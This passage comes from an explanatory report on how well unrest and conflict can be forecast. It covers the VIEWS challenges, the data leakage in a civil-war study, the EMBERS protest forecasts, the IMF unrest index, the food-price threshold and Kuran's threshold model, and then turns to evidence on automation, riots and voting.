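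Whether the best entries beat a no-change forecast depended on the score. The scoring committee relied on squared error and concluded that some did, both for countries and for the small squares. On a second score, which used absolute errors and penalised forecasts that got the direction wrong, the no-change forecast beat every country-level entry. The committee set that score aside because it seemed to favour the no-change forecast too much. The organisers replied that two entries for the small squares had beaten the no-change forecast in some months. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) later concluded that the no-change forecast had beaten most of the models on common measures.

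Most of the country-level models also failed to predict an outbreak in October 2020, when violence by Islamic State fighters spread from Mozambique into Tanzania.

Six months is a short test, and fighting in Ethiopia's Tigray region, which killed more than 1,300 people in one month, strongly affected the scores. But the teams had also submitted forecasts for 2017 to 2019, and the rankings for the two periods were similar. The top two country-level teams swapped places, and the top two for the squares stayed the same. A careful test on past data can therefore show which conflict model will forecast the future better.

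### The challenge to forecast a range of outcomes

A single predicted death toll can hide the risk of a massacre. An expected toll of 1.2 could mean a 60% chance of two deaths or a 1% chance of 120. The VIEWS team therefore asked entrants in its 2023/24 challenge to give a probability for every possible death toll. Thirteen teams submitted 24 entries. They used data up to April 2024 to forecast July 2024 to June 2025, and also produced test forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023.

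The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to amounts. For each possible death toll, the scorer takes the forecast probability that deaths will be at or below that number, subtracts 1 if they were and 0 if they were not, and squares the result. The CRPS is the sum of these squares, and lower is better.

Hegre and colleagues illustrate the scoring, in which lower is better, with two forecasts. The first gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101, and the second gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120. If nobody dies, the first forecast does far better, scoring 0.1² × 101 = 1.01 against 0.5² × 120 = 30 for the second. If 101 people die, the first does far worse because it was more confident of peace, scoring 0.9² × 101 = 81.81, while the second still scores 30.

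The organisers compared the entries with several simple rules. One predicted no deaths anywhere. Another, the no-change rule, assumed that the last known month would repeat, with some random variation. Others used the past twelve months as the range of possible outcomes. At the country level, the average scores for 2018 to 2023 (lower is better) were 49.4 for the past twelve months, 56.8 for no deaths and 158.2 for no change. A model that beats only the no-change rule on this score may therefore be worse than predicting no deaths anywhere.

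Mittermaier and colleagues came first for the small squares in the live period. Their scores for the earlier test years show how much such a model adds:

| Year | Mittermaier and colleagues' global model | No change | No deaths | Past 12 months, including neighbouring squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.386 | 0.144 | 0.147 |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.144 | 0.115 | 0.107 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.165 | 0.132 | 0.123 |
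| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.970 | 0.940 | 0.928 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.457 | 1.138 | 1.131 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 9.750 | 0.224 | 0.250 |
| Average | 0.436 | 2.145 | 0.449 | 0.448 |

On average, the model's error was 80% lower than that of the no-change forecast. Most of this improvement comes from 2023, when the no-change forecast repeated the very high death tolls of October 2022 for every month of the year. Without 2023, the improvement is 23%. Compared with predicting no deaths anywhere, the improvement is only 3%.

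Mittermaier and colleagues argue that 3% understates the model's value. More than 99% of the monthly observations are zeros, which every method predicts well, so even a large improvement in the few violent places barely changes the average. Their experiments with simulated data support this. When they compared models only in countries and years with some violence, their model clearly beat the simple rules.

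The yearly scores also reflect the number of deaths more than the quality of the forecasts. Across the six years, the correlation between the model's CRPS and the number of deaths was 0.99998. The higher scores in 2021 and 2022 therefore don't mean the model got worse, and only comparisons within the same year are informative.

Another recent model's results also differed by measure. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) tested a neural network called HydraNet on 36 months of held-out data. Its AUROC for state-based violence was 0.94, compared with 0.70 for a no-change forecast, but its Brier score was 0.012, compared with about 0.01. HydraNet was much better at ranking places by risk, but its probabilities were no more accurate overall.

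### How test data leaked into a study of civil war

Live competitions prevent an error that undermined a prominent result. In 2016 David Muchlinski and three colleagues compared two ways of predicting the onset of civil war. Logistic regression, the standard method, gives each variable a fixed weight. A random forest averages many decision trees, which each sort cases using a series of yes-or-no questions. The team's later reply, *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, notes that the data contained 115 onsets in 7,140 country-years. The random forest appeared much more accurate.

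Gill (2018), in *Adventures in Replication*, recounts that the journal then received two independent letters reporting technical problems. A later review, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), found that Muchlinski's team had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. This can leak answers as follows:

1. Researchers start with a table that has gaps, such as a country's income in a particular year.
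2. A program fills each gap using patterns in the whole table, including the rows that the researchers will later use as the test.
3. If the table also records whether war broke out, the program can use that information. A missing income in a year when war began may get a value typical of countries where wars begin.
4. The researchers divide the table into training and test rows, and the model learns from the training rows that such values go with war.
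5. The filled-in values in the test rows now hint at the answer, so the model scores better than it would in a real forecast.

Nobody could do this when forecasting 2027, because the outcomes for that year don't exist yet.

Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (2018), in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong*, identified a second problem. In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into, say, ten parts, fit the model on nine, score it on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test. Muchlinski's team used the same procedure both to choose the model's settings and to report its accuracy. If researchers try fifty settings and report the best score, that score is partly luck. Muchlinski's team also scored the random forest on cases used to fit it, although their paper described those cases as new.

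In their reply, Muchlinski and colleagues stood by their main claim and cited two other studies that favoured random forests. The 2022 review found leakage in both studies too, because they had reused data with filled-in gaps. Once the reviewers corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression.

Simple methods don't always do as well. When Mittermaier and colleagues tried logistic regression on their small squares, it performed two to three times worse than the tree-based methods. They had more than four million monthly observations, whereas Muchlinski's team had only 115 onsets. Data on upheaval in rich countries are much more like the smaller set.

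### How predictable is armed conflict?

The random forest result had already spread by the time the corrections came out. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg note that it appears in *Predicting armed conflict*, a 2017 essay in *Science* by Cederman and Weidmann. Mittermaier and colleagues cite the essay for two limits on forecasting: data on social and political conditions vary widely in quality, and past patterns can stop applying when circumstances change. The decline of the Task Force model fits the second limit.

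In *Conflict forecasting and its limits*, Chadefaux (2017) asked whether forecasts fail because of poor models and data or because some aspects of conflict are fundamentally unpredictable. Accuracy should improve gradually as researchers fix models and data, but fundamental unpredictability would limit how far it can improve. In *Being Policy Relevant in Peace Research means Forecasting*, Hegre, Metternich and colleagues (2017) welcomed the debate and argued for more forecasting.

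The two explanations are hard to separate. Mittermaier and colleagues point out that a war can look random because nobody recorded the intentions of the people who started it. Better data could in theory remove this uncertainty, but leaders planning a coup or a rebellion have good reason to hide their intentions. The small gains in the 2023/24 challenge are compatible with either explanation, and forecasters have to plan for surprises in both cases.

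### What rich countries could borrow

The fitted models are of little use for forecasting how an economic shock would affect a rich country. VIEWS would not count deaths from a riot over layoffs, because such a riot is not a state-based conflict. The models also learn mainly from past violence, which most rich countries lack. In a country with no conflict deaths, a forecast of zero gets a perfect CRPS every month, and any model that allows for some risk scores worse. The data for the 2023/24 challenge only partly covered the economy.

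VIEWS's testing method would transfer much better. The challenge organisers used death counts from an established outside source and published the scoring rules. They collected the forecasts before the events and, according to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), stored them securely until the outcomes were known. They also published the code for the simple rules used for comparison, so a team could not make its model look good by choosing a weak one.

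Researchers could run the same kind of competition on layoffs, strikes and protests over jobs, with "the same as the past twelve months" as one of the baselines to beat. Unlike civil wars in rich countries, these events happen often enough to test forecasts within a year or two. The organisers would need to score forecasts for places with no recent unrest separately, because otherwise a model could win by predicting more unrest where it is already common, such as strikes in France.

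## Forecasts of protests and riots

US intelligence agencies have already funded a live test of protest forecasting. For several years, an automated system issued daily forecasts of protests and strikes in ten Latin American countries, and an independent organisation scored them. Street protest is the outcome closest to what many people fear from AI in rich countries, and it happens often enough for forecasters to learn quickly whether they were right.

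The system was called EMBERS (Early Model Based Event Recognition using Surrogates). A partnership of universities and companies led by Virginia Tech built it with money from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

### How EMBERS worked

*'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that ran without human involvement from November 2012 and sent about 40 warnings a day. Each warning gave a date, a city, the group that would protest, the reason, whether to expect violence, and a probability. One warning predicted that people working in business would hold a violent protest in Caracas on 18 February 2014 over economic policy.

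The pipeline had four stages:

1. EMBERS collected tweets, news, blogs, Facebook event pages and economic data such as exchange rates.
2. Language software identified the people and places in each text and converted phrases such as "tomorrow" into calendar dates.
3. Five separate models made predictions.
4. A final program removed duplicates, filled in missing details and held back alerts that it rated as likely to be poor.

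The planned-protest model looked for announcements by searching for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. It excluded tweets that fewer than 20 people had retweeted. Another model started with a few words like "protest" and added terms that appeared alongside them, which is how it detected Venezuelan protests over a toilet paper shortage. A third tracked how topics spread between Twitter users. A statistical model combined counts of protest-related words with exchange rates, records of past events and the use of Tor, software that hides people's identity online. The last model assumed that the patterns of the previous three months would repeat.

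### Matching alerts with protests

Analysts at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, compiled a monthly list of protests from newspapers. An EMBERS alert could match a protest if it named the right country, gave a date within seven days of the protest, and was sent before a newspaper reported the event. Each alert could match only one protest. Precision is the share of alerts that matched a protest, and recall is the share of protests that an alert matched.

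MITRE's list was also the basis for a quality score from 0 to 4, with up to one point each for the date, place, type of event and group. For example, an alert would earn 0.71 for being two days off, 0.67 for naming the right state but the wrong city, 0.67 for giving the right reason but wrongly predicting violence, and 1 for identifying the right group, for a total of 3.05. That is close to the average of 3.11 that Ramakrishnan and colleagues report for one month, when precision was 0.69 and recall 0.82.

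Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, compare later results with IARPA's targets, shown here in brackets:

| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.59 (0.50) | 0.94 (0.65) | 0.87 (0.80) |
| Recall | 0.80 (0.50) | 0.65 (0.65) | 0.79 (0.80) |
| Lead time in days | 3.9 (1) | 7.5 (3) | 9.8 (7) |
| Quality, out of 4 | 2.57 (3.0) | 3.1 (3.25) | 3.4 (3.5) |

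These are good results for a live system, but the matching rules were generous. In a country with 60 protests a month, any date is within a week of about 30 of them, and a forecast could be matched to a protest at the other end of the country. The quality score is more informative, and its target was the only one EMBERS missed every time.

The lead time also overstates how early the alerts came, because it is measured to the newspaper report of a protest rather than to the protest itself. An alert sent after a protest but before the report would still count as early.

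The probabilities EMBERS attached to its alerts added little. Their average score, measured as one minus the Brier error so that higher is better, was 0.88 at month 36. But 87% of alerts had a match that month, so assigning 87% to every alert would have scored about 0.89. EMBERS also scored slightly below the equivalent baseline at months 12 and 24. Ramakrishnan and colleagues did find that alerts with higher probabilities matched more often, so the probabilities were somewhat informative, but they were not well calibrated.

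The fairest comparison for EMBERS is a base-rate model that projects forward the rate of protests over the past three months. EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher on quality, and about 1.0 higher when a match also required the forecast city to be within 300 km of the city where the protest happened. Most of the benefit came during upheavals. EMBERS was clearly better in June 2013, when protests swept Brazil, but the base-rate model did about as well in a quiet month such as November 2013.

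### Which protests did it miss?

The Brazilian protests began over a rise in bus fares from 3 to 3.20 reais and grew to include millions of people angry about corruption and public spending. EMBERS missed the start of the protests but forecast their growth and their spread between cities. About 68% of its alerts in this period came from its planned-protest model, which relies on organisers' announcements.

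News was more useful than social media for early warning because unions and parties tell the press about marches in advance, while people on Twitter discuss what is happening that day. Muthiah and colleagues compared each kind of source alone with the full system. With only news and other traditional sources, lead time rose by 30% but recall fell by a third. With only social media, lead time fell by 55%.

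Some of EMBERS's misses came partly from trouble reading dates. In early 2015 the team switched to new date-reading software and adapted the software's Spanish rules for Portuguese. The adapted rules worked badly, and EMBERS underestimated protests in Brazil that drew around a million people. In Mexico, it forecast a nationwide protest on 1 December 2014 but missed its size and most of the details, partly because users wrote the date as "#1Dmx".

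Other misses are harder to fix. Muthiah and colleagues classify protests by whether anyone can know their cause and timing in advance. It is easiest to forecast planned marches and regular protests, such as the weekly vigils of mothers whose children disappeared under Argentina's dictatorship. Spontaneous protests have known causes but unknown timing, because most incidents that could trigger a protest don't lead to one. When neither the cause nor the date is known, the team thinks forecasters may only be able to track a protest's momentum once it has begun.

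So a union's strike against AI layoffs would probably be easy to forecast a week ahead, but a riot set off by a single morning's events at a large employer would not. EMBERS covered protests about work. Its developers' list of unusual surges includes protests in Uruguay for a higher minimum wage, in Argentina over falling wages and employment, and in Ecuador over labour policy. They report that EMBERS consistently caught more of the protests in such surges than the base-rate model did.

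Unlike a weather forecast, a protest forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If a government reads an alert and settles the grievance, the organisers may cancel the march, and the forecast will look like a false alarm. A government could also use the alert to arrest the organisers. Muthiah and colleagues acknowledge the danger of abuse, but argue that better information about what citizens want could help some dictatorships negotiate a transition to democracy.

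IARPA's programme has since ended, and the scores that Muthiah and colleagues published stop at month 36. Rebuilding EMBERS would be difficult, because Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data in 2023. An older project, the Integrated Conflict Early Warning System, began with US military funding and forecast crises by country and month. It stopped releasing its public event data in 2023 too. The data set that replaced it, POLECAT, records events but does not forecast them.

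### Forecasting unrest a year ahead

Organisers rarely announce a protest a year in advance, so longer forecasts have to rely on conditions in the country. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has tried to forecast unrest this way, starting by building a measure of it. *Measuring Social Unrest Using Media Reports* (Barrett, Appendino and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Reported Social Unrest Index, which covers 130 countries. The index counts media reports containing words associated with unrest, and a sharp spike in a country's count marks a major event.

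In *Forecasting Social Unrest* (2021), another IMF paper, Chris Redl and Sandile Hlatshwayo used machine learning to estimate the risk of unrest in the following year. They covered 125 countries from 1996 to 2020 and gave the model more than 340 economic, social and political indicators. It forecast the next year's unrest correctly about two thirds of the time.

The paper's summary doesn't compare that figure with a simple baseline. If 15% of country-years bring unrest, someone who always predicted calm would be right 85% of the time. A model that correctly classified two thirds of the years with unrest and two thirds of the calm years would still be useful, because 26% of its alarms would be right, compared with the 15% base rate.

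The strongest predictors were a high level of existing unrest, food-price inflation and the spread of mobile phones. Existing unrest is the least surprising, since a no-change forecast uses it too. Mobile phones may have helped people organise in countries that were just getting them, but nearly everyone in a rich country already has one, so phone ownership is little help in predicting where AI might cause unrest.

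The IMF has kept updating the index of past unrest, but the updates don't test the 2021 forecasts. *Social Unrest is Rising, Adding to Risks for Global Economy* (Barrett 2022) reported that about 3% of countries had a large spike in unrest in February 2022, close to the highest level since the pandemic began. *Reported Social Unrest Index* (Barrett 2024) found that unrest worldwide had been broadly stable since June 2023, with major events concentrated in Europe and sub-Saharan Africa.

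Companies also sell forecasts over this horizon. In *Escalating unrest, polarisation, economic woes set stage for disruptive 2026* (2025), Verisk Maplecroft told governments, businesses and insurers to expect frequent disruptive protests and riots in 2026. It blamed political polarisation, strained public finances and social media, and listed seven of the world's biggest economies among the countries facing the most disruption.

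In June 2026 the firm told Reuters that global unrest had reached a six-year high in the second quarter, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Falling energy prices won't defuse rising risk of civil unrest* (2026). The outlook was right about the direction, but its headline warning had no probability or threshold, and the firm scored itself on its own index. The reasons for the unrest also differed partly from those in the outlook. The recent protests in the Reuters report, in Kenya, Indonesia and Bolivia, were about energy prices and the cost of living.

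### The food-price threshold

One of the most precise rules proposed for forecasting unrest is also based on living costs. *The Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa and the Middle East* (Lagi, Bertrand and Bar-Yam, 2011), from the New England Complex Systems Institute, compared the dates of food riots with the Food Price Index of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and concluded that riots become likely when the index rises above 210. The paper argues that poor people in food-importing countries judge their government largely by whether they can eat, and that once the government fails at that, any incident can start a revolt over all their other grievances.

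The institute sent a report to the US government on 13 December 2010, warning that food prices could cause social unrest and political instability. The Arab uprisings began in Tunisia four days later. However, Lagi and colleagues don't say that the report named Tunisia, a date or a probability. They published the threshold only in 2011, after seeing which prices had coincided with riots.

They calculate a probability of less than one in ten million that food riots would cluster above the threshold by chance. But they chose the threshold using the same riots, which makes this weaker evidence than the figure suggests. They treat the Arab uprisings as one event and put the chance that it would coincide with high prices at just under 6%, which is in effect the share of months since 1990 when prices were that high. One such coincidence only suggests a link between prices and the uprisings.

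The threshold can be tested on later years only after a conversion. In 2011, an index of 100 meant the average price in 2002–2004. Since 2020 it has meant the average for 2014–2016, when food cost about 1.75 times as much. The old threshold of 210 is therefore about 210 / 1.75, or 120, on the present scale. (The FAO has also revised the mix of foods in the index, so this is approximate.)

| Period | FAO index, 2014–2016 = 100 | Compared with 120 | Unrest worldwide |
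|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | About 132 | Above | Arab uprisings |
| Late 2019 | About 95–100 | Well below | High, with widespread protests in Latin America |
| Early 2022 | About 136–160 | Well above | Generally lower than in 2019 |
| Mid-2023 to mid-2024 | About 120 | Roughly equal | Broadly stable |

The threshold fails in both directions. Unrest was high in 2019 although food prices were below the threshold, and it was lower in early 2022 although the index was heading for a record. The 2022 spike did coincide with one major success for the theory, when Sri Lankans protesting shortages of food and fuel forced out their president that July. But Sri Lanka had also run out of foreign currency, and most countries that faced the same world prices had no such revolt.

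Defenders of the threshold can reasonably point out that Covid-19 was still keeping some people at home in early 2022, and that governments can protect their citizens from world prices with subsidies, as Lagi and colleagues say some did in 2011. Lagi and colleagues also calculated an inflation-adjusted threshold. US consumer prices rose about 30% between early 2011 and March 2022, and raising the threshold by that much takes it to about 156, which prices exceeded only briefly. But a rule that needs adjusting for inflation, subsidies and disease is no longer a simple warning rule, and none of these points explains 2019.

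A second forecast in the same paper went wrong in a different way. Lagi and colleagues extended the underlying upward trend in prices and predicted that it would cross the threshold in July 2012, or in 2013 if adjusted for inflation, and that lasting and growing global disruption would follow. The index stayed near 210 on the old scale in 2012 and 2013, then fell to around 160 by 2015.

*South African Riots* (2013), from the same line of research, linked unrest in South Africa to the food crisis and the American drought of 2012. Explanations like this are easy to find while prices are high. Brazil's bus-fare protests also happened when the index was close to 210, so they would count as a success for the threshold even though they weren't about food.

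### Why is the timing so hard to predict?

The economist Timur Kuran argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) that people who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak. Everyone then underestimates how many others feel the same, and a small event can reveal how widespread the discontent is. On this account, uprisings could surprise forecasters even if researchers measured hardship perfectly.

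Each person in Kuran's model has a private opinion, x, between 0 (fully for the government) and 1 (fully for the opposition), and expects a share S of the population to support the opposition openly. The person compares two pay-offs:

Support the government: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Support the opposition: F(S) + N(x)

The functions f and F are the social rewards of being on each side, which grow with the number of people on that side. N is the satisfaction of expressing one's opinion honestly. As S rises, the opposition becomes more attractive, so each person has a threshold at which they switch to it. Those who most dislike the government switch earliest, because they lose the most by staying silent.

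In an example with ten people, each person's threshold is the number of others who must already be protesting before that person will join.

| Person | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Protesters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Town 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

In Town 1, A protests alone. B and C would each join a crowd of two, but only A is there, so everyone else stays home. In Town 2, B is slightly bolder and joins A. Two protesters are enough for C to join, three are enough for D, and so on until all ten people are protesting.

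The towns differ only in B's threshold, by one person. The average threshold is 4.6 in Town 1 and 4.5 in Town 2, so a pollster would find them almost identical. The difference might come from something as minor as a bad week for B. A visitor who stood beside A for an hour would have the same effect in Town 1, because B and C would then see a crowd of two.

A town with a lower average threshold can even have a smaller protest. In a third town where all ten people have a threshold of 1, the average is far lower, but nobody protests because nobody will go first. Larger groups have the same problem. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) discuss a version by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who developed the threshold model before Kuran. In it, groups of 100 people are drawn at random from one population, and small differences between the groups make protests stall at very different sizes. So even someone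 who knew the exact distribution of discontent in a country could not predict what would happen in a particular town.

Kuran supports his argument with cases in which well-informed people with a great deal at stake failed to foresee a revolution. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. Early in 1917, Lenin told an audience that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's great upheaval. Kuran's later paper *Now out of Never* (1991) extends the argument to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe.

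These cases fit the theory, but Kuran chose revolutions that had surprised people, and a forecaster could use the theory to excuse almost any miss. The theory does have some testable content. Kuran defines a society's "revolutionary potential" as the share of people who could end up switching sides minus the share who would have to switch first to start the shift. If support for the opposition starts at zero but could jump to 100% once it passes 20%, the potential is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. But calculating it requires knowing the private opinions that people are hiding.

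In a democracy, people have less to hide and pollsters can ask them directly whether they are angry about losing work to AI, so public anger should be easier to measure than it was in Iran. People would still have thresholds for joining a protest, because someone who complains freely to a pollster may not want to be one of three people at a demonstration or the first in the office to walk out.

Kuran's theory also casts doubt on explanations of past upheavals. After a revolution, people who kept quiet for years describe their old grievances freely, and some exaggerate them to look loyal to the new rulers. Historians then have plenty of evidence that the revolution was inevitable, but forecasters had almost none of it beforehand.

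## What earlier waves of automation did to unrest and voting

Forecasts of AI-driven unrest usually assume that people who lose work to machines will protest, strike or riot. Kuran's theory suggests why the timing of such an outburst would be hard to predict, but it doesn't address whether job losses make one more likely. In past waves of automation, the clearest evidence that they do comes from English farm labourers in 1830. But several large losses of work brought little unrest, and most research on recent automation measures votes instead.

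### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) explain why such workers had reason to be angry. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46%, but real wages rose by only 14% while working hours grew by 20%. Power looms eventually cut hand-loom weavers' earnings to bare subsistence. The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula to fight Napoleon's army in 1808, and the machines kept spreading.

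The war with France had also cut exports, and food was expensive, so the Luddite risings alone can't show how much of the anger was about machines. Researchers need to compare many places that went through the same war and weather but had different numbers of machines.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) made this kind of comparison for the Swing riots, the largest wave of unrest in English history. The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and were named after "Captain Swing", the fictional leader whose name rioters signed to threatening letters. By 1832 there had been more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities across 45 counties. The army put the rising down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

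Many rioters wanted to get rid of the threshing machine, which separates grain from the rest of the plant. Labourers had done this work by hand with a flail, and it provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times.

Nobody kept a register of these machines, so Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements. Most either offered a farm that came with a machine or were placed by manufacturers who listed their customers. They added machines mentioned in official farming surveys and matched the results to riot records in 9,674 parishes.

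Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of the others. This gap could understate the machines' effect, because farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying one. It could also overstate the effect if some other feature of a parish made both machines and riots more likely.

Caprettini and Voth therefore used the soil to isolate the effect of the machines:

1. Early machines were profitable only for wheat. Oats and barley were cheaper to thresh by hand.
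2. English farmers grew more wheat on light soils, because heavy British clay holds water and is hard to work.
3. Farmers on clay therefore had less reason to buy a machine. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many recorded machines as parishes with none.
4. Farmers did not choose their soil, and clay parishes were similar to the rest in occupations, poor relief and unrest before 1830. If they also had fewer riots in 1830–32, the likeliest reason is that they had fewer machines.

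The average number of riots fell from over 0.4 per parish on the lightest soils to under 0.2 on the heaviest. Caprettini and Voth estimate from this that each additional machine led to about 6.5 more riots, with a plausible range of roughly 3 to 10.

That figure almost certainly overstates the effect of one machine, because most machines never appeared in the newspapers. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes (11%) had a machine advertised. If the records include about one machine in nine everywhere, each recorded machine represents nine real ones, and the effect of a single machine would be nearer to 0.7 riots. That is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

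The method also assumes that soil affected riots only through machines. Earlier unrest was similar across soil types, which supports this assumption but doesn't rule out something that affected only wheat districts in 1830, such as that year's poor harvest. Still, this is much better evidence of cause than we have for most riots.

### Where labourers had somewhere else to go

When Caprettini and Voth split the parishes in half by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres, they found that the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the nearer half. Their explanation is that labourers who could find work in a mill town left instead of rioting.

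Access to land seems to have mattered too. Poor families had kept a cow or some sheep on common land, and they became dependent on wages when landowners enclosed it. The link between machines and riots was markedly stronger in districts where landowners had enclosed more land.

Both results are weaker than the main one. The soil method needs a large sample, so Caprettini and Voth used simple correlations for these comparisons, and they call the results "suggestive". Parishes near Manchester differed from remote ones in many ways besides the supply of jobs.

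### Robots and votes

Unlike English labourers in 1830, people who lose work to machines in a rich country today can usually vote. Most of the research on recent automation looks at how they vote, and it concerns industrial robots, which weld, assemble and pack goods in factories.

Nearly all of it measures how exposed an area is to robots in the same way:

Exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × rise in robots per worker in that industry)

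Researchers estimate a town's exposure to robots from its mix of industries, without counting the robots in the town itself. If 20% of a town's jobs are in car-making, where firms add 10 robots per thousand workers, and its other industries add none, the town's exposure is 0.2 × 10, or 2 robots per thousand workers.

*We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) applied this measure to 83 elections in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. Firms buy more robots in good times, which could distort the comparison, so the paper predicted each country's robot adoption from adoption in the same industries in other countries. A one-standard-deviation rise in a region's exposure, a fairly large but not unusual difference, raised the radical right's vote share by 1.8 percentage points. The average share was 5.7%. Without the correction, the estimate is about 0.8 points.

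They also estimated how vulnerable individual voters were to robots. For about 100,000 people in a European survey, they used age, sex, education and region to predict what job each person would have held in the early 1990s, before most of the robots arrived. This captures people who never got the factory job they would once have had. The published version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), found that the link between vulnerability and radical-right support remained after allowing for nativism, traditional values and worries about status. Bocconi University, where all three work, puts the gap in radical-right voting between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure at 3.5 percentage points, when average support was about 5%.

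The individual result is harder to interpret than the regional one. Every voter in a given election faces the same national pace of robot adoption, so voters' measured exposure to robots differs only by age, sex, education and region. Less educated men tend to vote for the radical right for other reasons as well. In the 2019 version, controlling for occupation and values reduced the estimate by about a quarter, which suggests that some of it reflects voters' other characteristics rather than the effect of robots. Stanig told PsyPost that the study documents one of many processes behind the change in European politics.

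Anelli and colleagues found no gain for left-wing parties, even though workers who lose out to robots might be expected to support parties that promise to compensate them. Stanig suspected the decline of trade unions was partly responsible and was collecting data to test this.

### Did robots elect Donald Trump?

Frey and colleagues compared the change in the Republican vote between the 2012 and 2016 US presidential elections in 3,108 counties with the change in exposure to robots from 2011 to 2015. In their preferred estimate, each additional robot per thousand workers raised Trump's share of the vote by 1.3 percentage points. This implies that the shift towards him was about 0.9 points larger in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. The average county moved 5.9 points towards the Republicans.

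They then calculated who would have won with fewer new robots:

| Rise in robot exposure, 2011–15 | States that change sides | Trump's electoral votes | Clinton's electoral votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | – | 306 | 232 |
| 10% smaller | Michigan | 290 | 248 |
| 75% smaller | Michigan, Wisconsin | 280 | 258 |
| 95% smaller | Michigan, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania | 260 | 278 |

Clinton wins only in the last row, because Pennsylvania switches to her by 0.01 percentage points. The 1.3-point estimate has a plausible range of about 0.6 to 2.1, and any value even slightly below the middle of that range leaves Trump president. With the simple regression estimate of 0.5 points, Trump would have kept Pennsylvania by about 0.4 points. The evidence reasonably supports a modest effect on votes, but it is far too imprecise to support the claim about who won.

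The calculation also assumes that nothing else would have changed without robots, but some factories might have lost business to competitors and closed, and the candidates might have campaigned elsewhere. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Robotization and the Political Response of Politicians*, found that Trump made more late-campaign visits to areas with more exposure to robots, while Clinton did not. Campaigning may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of robots. Trump barely mentioned technology and blamed politicians and globalisation for the lost jobs, so voters may have been responding to the losses without blaming machines.

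### Why West Germany moved the other way

West Germany has far more robots than most of Europe, and its voters reacted differently to automation. Schöll and Kurer (2023), in *How technological change affects regional voting patterns*, followed 324 West German counties and found that support for socially progressive parties rose in those with more robots or more investment in computing, while support for the centre-right and the authoritarian right fell.

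Schöll and Kurer accept that workers threatened by automation tend to turn to the radical right. But in West Germany, new service jobs more than replaced the factory jobs that disappeared. Older factory workers retired, younger people trained for different work, and others moved in from elsewhere. The new jobs often required a degree, and people in such jobs tend to vote for progressive parties. These changes in who lived and worked in a county affected its vote more than the anger of those who lost out.

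In the United States, by contrast, earlier research that Frey and colleagues cite found that robots reduced employment and wages in the places most exposed to them. Together with the Swing riots, this suggests that the availability of other work strongly influences how people react. But the new German jobs mostly went to people other than those who had lost the old ones, so some residents can be worse off even in a county that does well overall.

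None of these studies measures unrest directly. Voting for a radical party is legal, private and quick, whereas rioting requires other people and can lead to prison. Angry votes might be an early sign of unrest or a substitute for it. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) summarises research in which people who feared losing status moved towards the radical right, while those already in hardship became more apathetic. If that holds for AI, anger could peak before most of the job losses and fade once they happen.

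### What is known about exposure to AI

Robots mainly replaced factory workers, but AI can also do much of the work of lawyers, programmers and clerks. Two studies reached opposite conclusions about how exposure to AI relates to support for the populist or radical right in Europe.

*How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* compares survey answers from 26 European countries with a measure of how much AI patents overlap with the tasks in each occupation. People in more exposed occupations were more likely to support the radical right. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, which combines surveys and experiments in Western Europe, finds that people in exposed occupations were less likely to support the populist right, the left or redistribution, and more likely to support the mainstream right.

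The most likely reason for the conflict is that "exposure" only means AI can do some of the tasks in a job. AI could make an exposed lawyer richer or put them out of work. Exposed workers are also often well paid, and well-paid people tend to oppose redistribution anyway, so the result depends heavily on which other differences between workers the researchers control for. The data from 26 countries come from survey rounds between 2016 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so few of these workers can have been reacting to AI in their own jobs.

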